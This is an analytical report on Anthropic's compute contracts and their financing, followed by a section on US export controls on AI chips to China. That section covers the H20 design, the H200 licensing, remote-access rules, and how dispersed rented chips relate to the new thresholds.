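Anthropic can get out of some of these commitments. About $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total is in contracts that a party can end or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. Subtracting it leaves about $682 billion, the closest available figure for what Anthropic owes regardless of what its customers do. Some of that still depends on suppliers delivering the capacity.

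Anthropic's firmest commitments are its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If it spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Low usage doesn't release it from any of the three contracts, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

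The SpaceXAI deals are much less binding. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December until the deals ended, instead of the headline $120.5 billion.

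### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of the total in the 12 months after September 2026. The table compares that with its revenue over the same period, starting from the third quarter's $17.0 billion.

| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue over the 12 months | Commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | $40 billion | 177% |
| 0% | $68 billion | 104% |
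| +10% | $87 billion | 82% |
| +20% | $109 billion | 65% |
| +47% | $195 billion | 36% |

Even if revenue fell 20% every quarter, the gap would be about $31 billion before salaries and other costs. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year.

The later payments are harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. About $381 billion of that falls in the 39 months after the first year, which works out to $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some of this spending is cancellable, but Anthropic will probably sign new contracts if it keeps growing.

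Customers have made few commitments in return. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from usage-based fees, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, little more than 1% of what it has since agreed to pay suppliers. It now offers discounts to customers that commit to minimum spending for several years.

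Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that if the company reserves too little capacity, customers will go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. That should leave a margin if growth is somewhat below expectations, but the margin depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and few companies have grown this way before.

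Anthropic also kept raising capital. In November 2026, it went public in a share offering of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A company that could pay its current compute bill from usage still had good reason to hold a lot of investors' money, because suppliers and lenders need to believe it can keep paying for years.

### Capital that other companies spend

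Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Landlords, cloud companies and chip owners raise the capital for the buildings and hardware, and Anthropic pays them back through years of rent, so the compute is mostly a running cost for Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows the money in one such project, which will give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs:

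1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. Investors commit $34.5 billion of loans to a company that exists only for this deal. It draws the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
3. The company buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover part of any remaining loss.

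Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the project, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a data centre company, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Broadcom's support makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest protected loan and 8.5% on the unprotected one. On the $24 billion protected loan, that 2.75-point difference would come to $660 million a year. Epoch AI points out that part of the difference reflects the protected lenders' right to be repaid first.

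Anthropic can also borrow to cover its chip leases. Broadcom has agreed to provide up to $42 billion for them through notes on which 9% interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). At that rate, a dollar of lease payments deferred for five years would cost Anthropic $1.54.

Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion more, both with conditions. Zinner reports that Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose access to some of this money when sales are weak and it needs the money most.

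### Whether lenders will supply enough

Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the building programme, yet the companies involved arranged nearly $50 billion of debt for it. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, so Epoch AI expects lenders to support much larger projects. A record of regular payments should make later loans cheaper.

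This is good evidence that lenders would finance one large project, but the next ones are much bigger. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, the computing systems alone would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom protected lenders to the same extent each time, its maximum exposure would rise from $29 billion to about $580 billion. It probably couldn't promise that much, so lenders would have to accept more of the risk.

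In *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) reported for the news site Semafor in October that lenders' fear and exasperation were growing noticeably. The Information also described capital as the primary bottleneck in its account of a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Those companies have to borrow heavily to buy the chips, so they know the problem well, but they also benefit if investors see lending to them as an opportunity.

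Higher interest rates alone would not slow the build-out much. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years in equal annual instalments costs about $8.2 billion a year at 6% interest and $9.1 billion at 10%. The increase is only 11% because the loans are short, so most of each instalment repays the sum borrowed. A developer with Anthropic's margins could pay it. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable rate, which can happen quickly after one large default.

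Epoch AI's August conclusion and Hoffman's October report are therefore compatible. A lack of money had not stopped the largest developers from adding compute by late 2026, but it could within a few years if loans have to grow as fast as planned. Smaller developers would run short of money first, since they have neither Anthropic's cash nor suppliers willing to guarantee their debts.

### OpenAI's larger bill

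OpenAI seems to depend more on outside capital, though its public figures are less complete. Its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its president expected it to spend $50 billion on compute that year. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of 58 cents spent on compute per dollar of revenue, OpenAI would have needed about $86 billion of revenue in 2026, more than three times the February rate.

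But its compute spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, which reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The two companies may therefore soon need similar amounts.

### Who loses if demand disappoints

Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, because the company would have to spend its cash on capacity that customers didn't want. If the cash ran out, its suppliers and lenders would lose money too. The next table shows how they would divide a loss on the TPU deal if Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion. In practice, it would owe less, because lenders release the money in stages and Anthropic repays it over time.

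| Value recovered from the equipment | Broadcom pays | Protected lenders lose | Unprotected lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the debt | 0 | 0 | $3.5 billion |
| 60% | $9.3 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| 30% | $19.7 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The recovery would depend on why Anthropic failed. If its customers had moved to a competitor, the competitor would need more chips and might take over the equipment at a good price. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, many owners would be selling at once. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, warned in Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) that such a glut could make some data centres uneconomic and bankrupt some of their owners.

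Owners of buildings and power plants bear risk for longer than owners of chips. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data centre agreements run for 20. A power plant built for one campus may have few other customers nearby. But a site with a working grid connection should attract other tenants as long as power is scarce.

Other suppliers would have to find new customers for the capacity. SpaceXAI could lose Anthropic's rent on 90 days' notice. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI, could in theory lease its data centres to someone else if OpenAI faltered, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Boom’s Second Act* (2025). Either company might have to accept much lower rent.

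### Training on chips that customers no longer need

Most chips that serve users can also train models. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, said in a share filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software that moves work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This software should help Anthropic find new uses for idle capacity.

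Rollouts would be the easiest use for freed chips. Scattered serving sites would be less useful for pretraining, and chips designed only for fast decoding would be of little use for pretraining wherever they were located.

Suppose a developer pays $100 a year for chips, in roughly Anthropic's proportions. It uses $70 worth for R&D and $30 worth to serve customers, who pay it $170. If demand halves, $15 worth of chips becomes available for R&D, which can grow by 21%. But revenue falls to $85, which doesn't cover the $100 for chips, let alone salaries.

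The developer owes most of the rent whether or not it uses the chips, so training on idle ones costs almost nothing extra. A fall in demand could therefore speed up training by freeing chips, as long as the developer still has cash. If it went bankrupt, competitors with money could rent the same chips cheaply and train on them instead.

The effect would last only as long as the existing chips stayed competitive. Lenders that had just lost money would finance fewer new data centres, and developers would have less revenue to offer as security. Since many new sites take more than a year to build, training compute could keep growing for a while after demand fell and then slow sharply.

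## Export controls on chips suited to inference

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, mostly based on their arithmetic speed. That speed is a good guide to a chip's value for pretraining but not for rollouts and serving, because decode is memory-bound. Nvidia took advantage of this when it designed the H20 for China.

### What the 2023 limits missed

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

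TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

From October 2023, a company needed a licence to sell China any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 also needed a licence, unless they spread their arithmetic over an unusually large area of silicon. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and the rules set no limits on memory.

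According to Nvidia's datasheet, the H100's listed arithmetic speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some zeros in the weights, and are half as high without it. The table uses the lower figures, which are comparable with those in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
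|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

One H20 is 19% faster than an H100 when memory bandwidth is the limit, but it takes 6.7 H20s to replace one H100 when arithmetic is the limit. Three weeks after the US announced the rules, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

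RL falls between the two. In the earlier illustrative case, chips reached 8% of their peak speed in decode and 40% in training. If those chips are H100s, and decode stays memory-bound on the H20, the H100 and H20 compare as follows.

| Work | Chip time on H20s, relative to H100s |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.7 |
| RL, every rollout used | 3.0 |
| RL, half the rollouts discarded | 2.2 |
| RL, three quarters discarded | 1.6 |
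| Decode alone | 0.84 |

The more a developer's compute goes into generating text, the less the 2023 limits slow it down.

In practice the H20 would often do worse than this. Prefill is compute-bound, so agents that read long files would lose much of the benefit. Large batches are also a problem, at least for models like Kimi K2.6, whose form of attention saves memory traffic by doing more arithmetic. A GB200 rack never becomes compute-bound on Kimi's 32,000-token rollouts. Matching that rack's memory bandwidth would take 144 H20s, which at rated speeds would become compute-bound at about 120 rollouts, fewer than one per chip. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, is therefore rather poorly suited to the Chinese models that use this form of attention, which DeepSeek introduced.

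### How the limits changed

| Date | What the US limited | Sales that followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, in total and per area of silicon | Nvidia sold the H20 |
| December 2024 | Separate HBM stacks | Chips with HBM already inside stayed on sale |
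| April 2025 | The H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | H20 sales stopped |
| July 2025 | The H20 still, but with licences on offer | Few |
| January 2026 | Chips up to about the H200's level, case by case | Minimal at first, then $2.4 billion in one quarter |
| November 2026 | Chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China |

The US government justified the 2022 rules by the risk that China's military would use American chips in supercomputers and AI. Nvidia could still sell the H800 to China because it had slower links between chips than the H100. It kept the H100's arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In 2023 the government dropped link speed from the criteria, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip from the controls.

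The December 2024 controls were the first on memory. They covered stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. The aim was to hold back China's own AI chips. Chinese chipmakers now needed a US licence to buy bare stacks, but Chinese cloud companies could still buy H20s, each of which contained 96 gigabytes of HBM.

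In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the government reversed this decision three months later. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress.

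In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, before it took effect. At the same time, the government warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse export licences for such chips, but it agreed to review applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its US shipments, an independent American laboratory had to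 test the chips, and buyers had to screen remote users.

This rule does limit memory bandwidth, but the limit is 1.6 times the H20's bandwidth, and the TPP limit is almost nine times the H20's TPP. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

US permission to export H200 chips to China led to few sales at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. In July 2026 he told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reports few shipments, even though more buyers had licences. In August, ByteDance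 and Tencent became the first large companies to receive deliveries, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and announced in November that it had stopped these sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 sells for about $30,000, those sales amount to about 80,000 chips, with less than 5% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

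### The case for selling

ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have to buy from Huawei and its rivals, whose revenue pays for better chips. Selling to Chinese companies keeps their engineers writing software for Nvidia's hardware, earns Nvidia money for research, and leaves the US government with a supply it could cut off in a crisis. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market did the United States a disservice, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

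ITIF also pointed out that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. Its design dates from 2022, and American developers already had the newer Blackwell generation. Rubin was due in 2026.

### The case for tighter limits

The Institute for Progress argues that using a slightly older chip is less of a handicap for inference than for training. It estimates that, per dollar, Nvidia's H200 provides about 70% of the training arithmetic of the B300, a leading Blackwell chip, but similar memory bandwidth. Chinese developers using H200s could therefore match an American training cluster for about 50% more money, and would pay hardly any more for many inference workloads. They would pay up to five times as much for the workloads that suit Blackwell best.

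Reasoning models strengthen this argument because they give developers more uses for inference chips, which can generate rollouts and synthetic data, run research agents and serve users. The Institute for Progress suggests that if AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, a lead in total inference compute could be the key to a lead in capabilities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the returns compound, since more chips lead to better products, whose revenue funds more research.

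The Carnegie Endowment considers the number of chips exported most important, and expects a few hundred thousand H200s to have a very different effect from several million. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, American companies would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as Chinese companies, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These ratios compare arithmetic capacity. An H200 has 60% of a B300's memory bandwidth but only about 40% of its 8-bit arithmetic speed, so the same exports would close more of the gap in memory bandwidth, and therefore in generating rollouts.

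Exports can also use up high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that American buyers need. One million H200s contain as much HBM as about 760,000 GB200 chips. The January rule requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. This should help, but their claims are hard to check when HBM is short everywhere.

Supporters of limits dispute the claim that sales discourage Chinese chipmakers. They argue that China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand, so imports add to the total instead of replacing domestic chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that good chips and large volumes are both necessary. Representative John Moolenaar similarly wanted the government to compare the H20 with what China could make at scale, not with Nvidia's best chips (quoted in Gadget Review's *Behind Nvidia's H20 Chip Drama*).

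The events of 2026 count against the argument that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American hardware. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Beijing refused most H200 deliveries, and cites a Georgetown researcher's view that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. The United States can't keep Chinese developers dependent on hardware that their government blocks. The Institute for Progress had predicted that Beijing would protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did, but it had also expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers.

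Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate in which opponents of buying H200s used the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw a chip at any time. ITIF's side can therefore argue that steady sales from 2023 might have kept more customers than three years of changing rules did, though by 2026 it was probably too late to test this.

### Chip supply inside China

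Chinese developers have said that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to research. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show most of their compute spending going to R&D, but both are much smaller and have fewer users to serve.

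China's own production has not filled the gap. The Institute for Progress estimated China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Output is low because China can make few advanced processor dies and HBM stacks. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027.

Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of 12,032 and memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Its TPP is five times that of the H20, but its bandwidth is 20% lower. The 910C should therefore be slower at decode in small batches than the H20, which Nvidia cut down to satisfy the export rules.

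The comparison suggests that the HBM controls matter more for inference than the limits on arithmetic do. The Institute for Progress cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make 2.75 times as many dies for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the start. Huawei can turn those dies into finished chips only if it finds enough HBM. It is hard to say how much of the HBM shortage comes from the 2024 controls, because China started late in HBM and the United States also restricts chipmaking machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described additional equipment controls as early as October 2023.

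### Chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also use American chips without importing them. Since 2023, the US government has required a licence for sales to companies based in China, even if they install the chips in another country. It restated this rule in guidance in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). But the guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators to shut down (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), and a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner.

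*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US had licensed up to about 100,000 H200s for each company, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Technopolis News goes further, reporting that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. It doesn't describe the signs, so the claim is hard to assess. It quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

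Revenue figures are better evidence that renting was important. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that new limits on foreign data centres would cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of revenue in the next year. Nvidia's direct sales to China peaked in 2026 at an annual rate of under $10 billion. Some of the forecast loss would come from customers with no link to China, but the rented supply still looks several times as large as the direct supply.

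The US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China. The rule also covers owners who start serving such companies later, and data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, unless the chips are for an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements. The stated reason is that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*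 (2026), describes the change as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments.

The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s reach it. The threshold again measures arithmetic performance, not memory bandwidth. If H20s counted towards the total, a data centre could supply about 5,070 of them before reaching the threshold, with 5.6 times the memory bandwidth of the 760 H200s. H20s may not count at all, because Nvidia designed them to fall outside the category of chips that the rule covers.

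### Whether dispersed rollouts weaken the controls

Inside China, dispersal mainly helps developers use the chips they already have. A developer can keep its few H100-class chips for the trainer and generate rollouts on H20s, 910Cs and older hardware elsewhere. If the developer discards half its rollouts, as in the case above, each H100 used for training could keep up with the output of about 2.8 H20s. One difficulty would be rounding mismatches between different makers' chips. Another is Huawei's software, which the Institute for Progress describes as prone to malfunction.

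Spreading rented chips across several sites abroad could help a developer stay below the new threshold. If it rented 700 H200s at each of ten sites, each site would have a TPP of about 11 million, just under the limit, and nearly as much memory bandwidth as six GB200 racks. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so they would lose little if a site's owner copied the weights.

The bureau seems to have anticipated this, since the limit also applies to the total across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An RL run that divides each batch among its sites probably fits that description. But the licence requirement depends on what the seller or owner knows, and if ten different companies own the sites, each sees only a customer renting 700 chips.

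The trainer could also fit below the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H200s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days, roughly four times the highest estimate for DeepSeek-R1's entire RL run. That is about a fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs had passed by May 2025. A developer trying to match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would need about 2,300 sites of this size and would have to keep the sites' owners from noticing that they all served the same customer.
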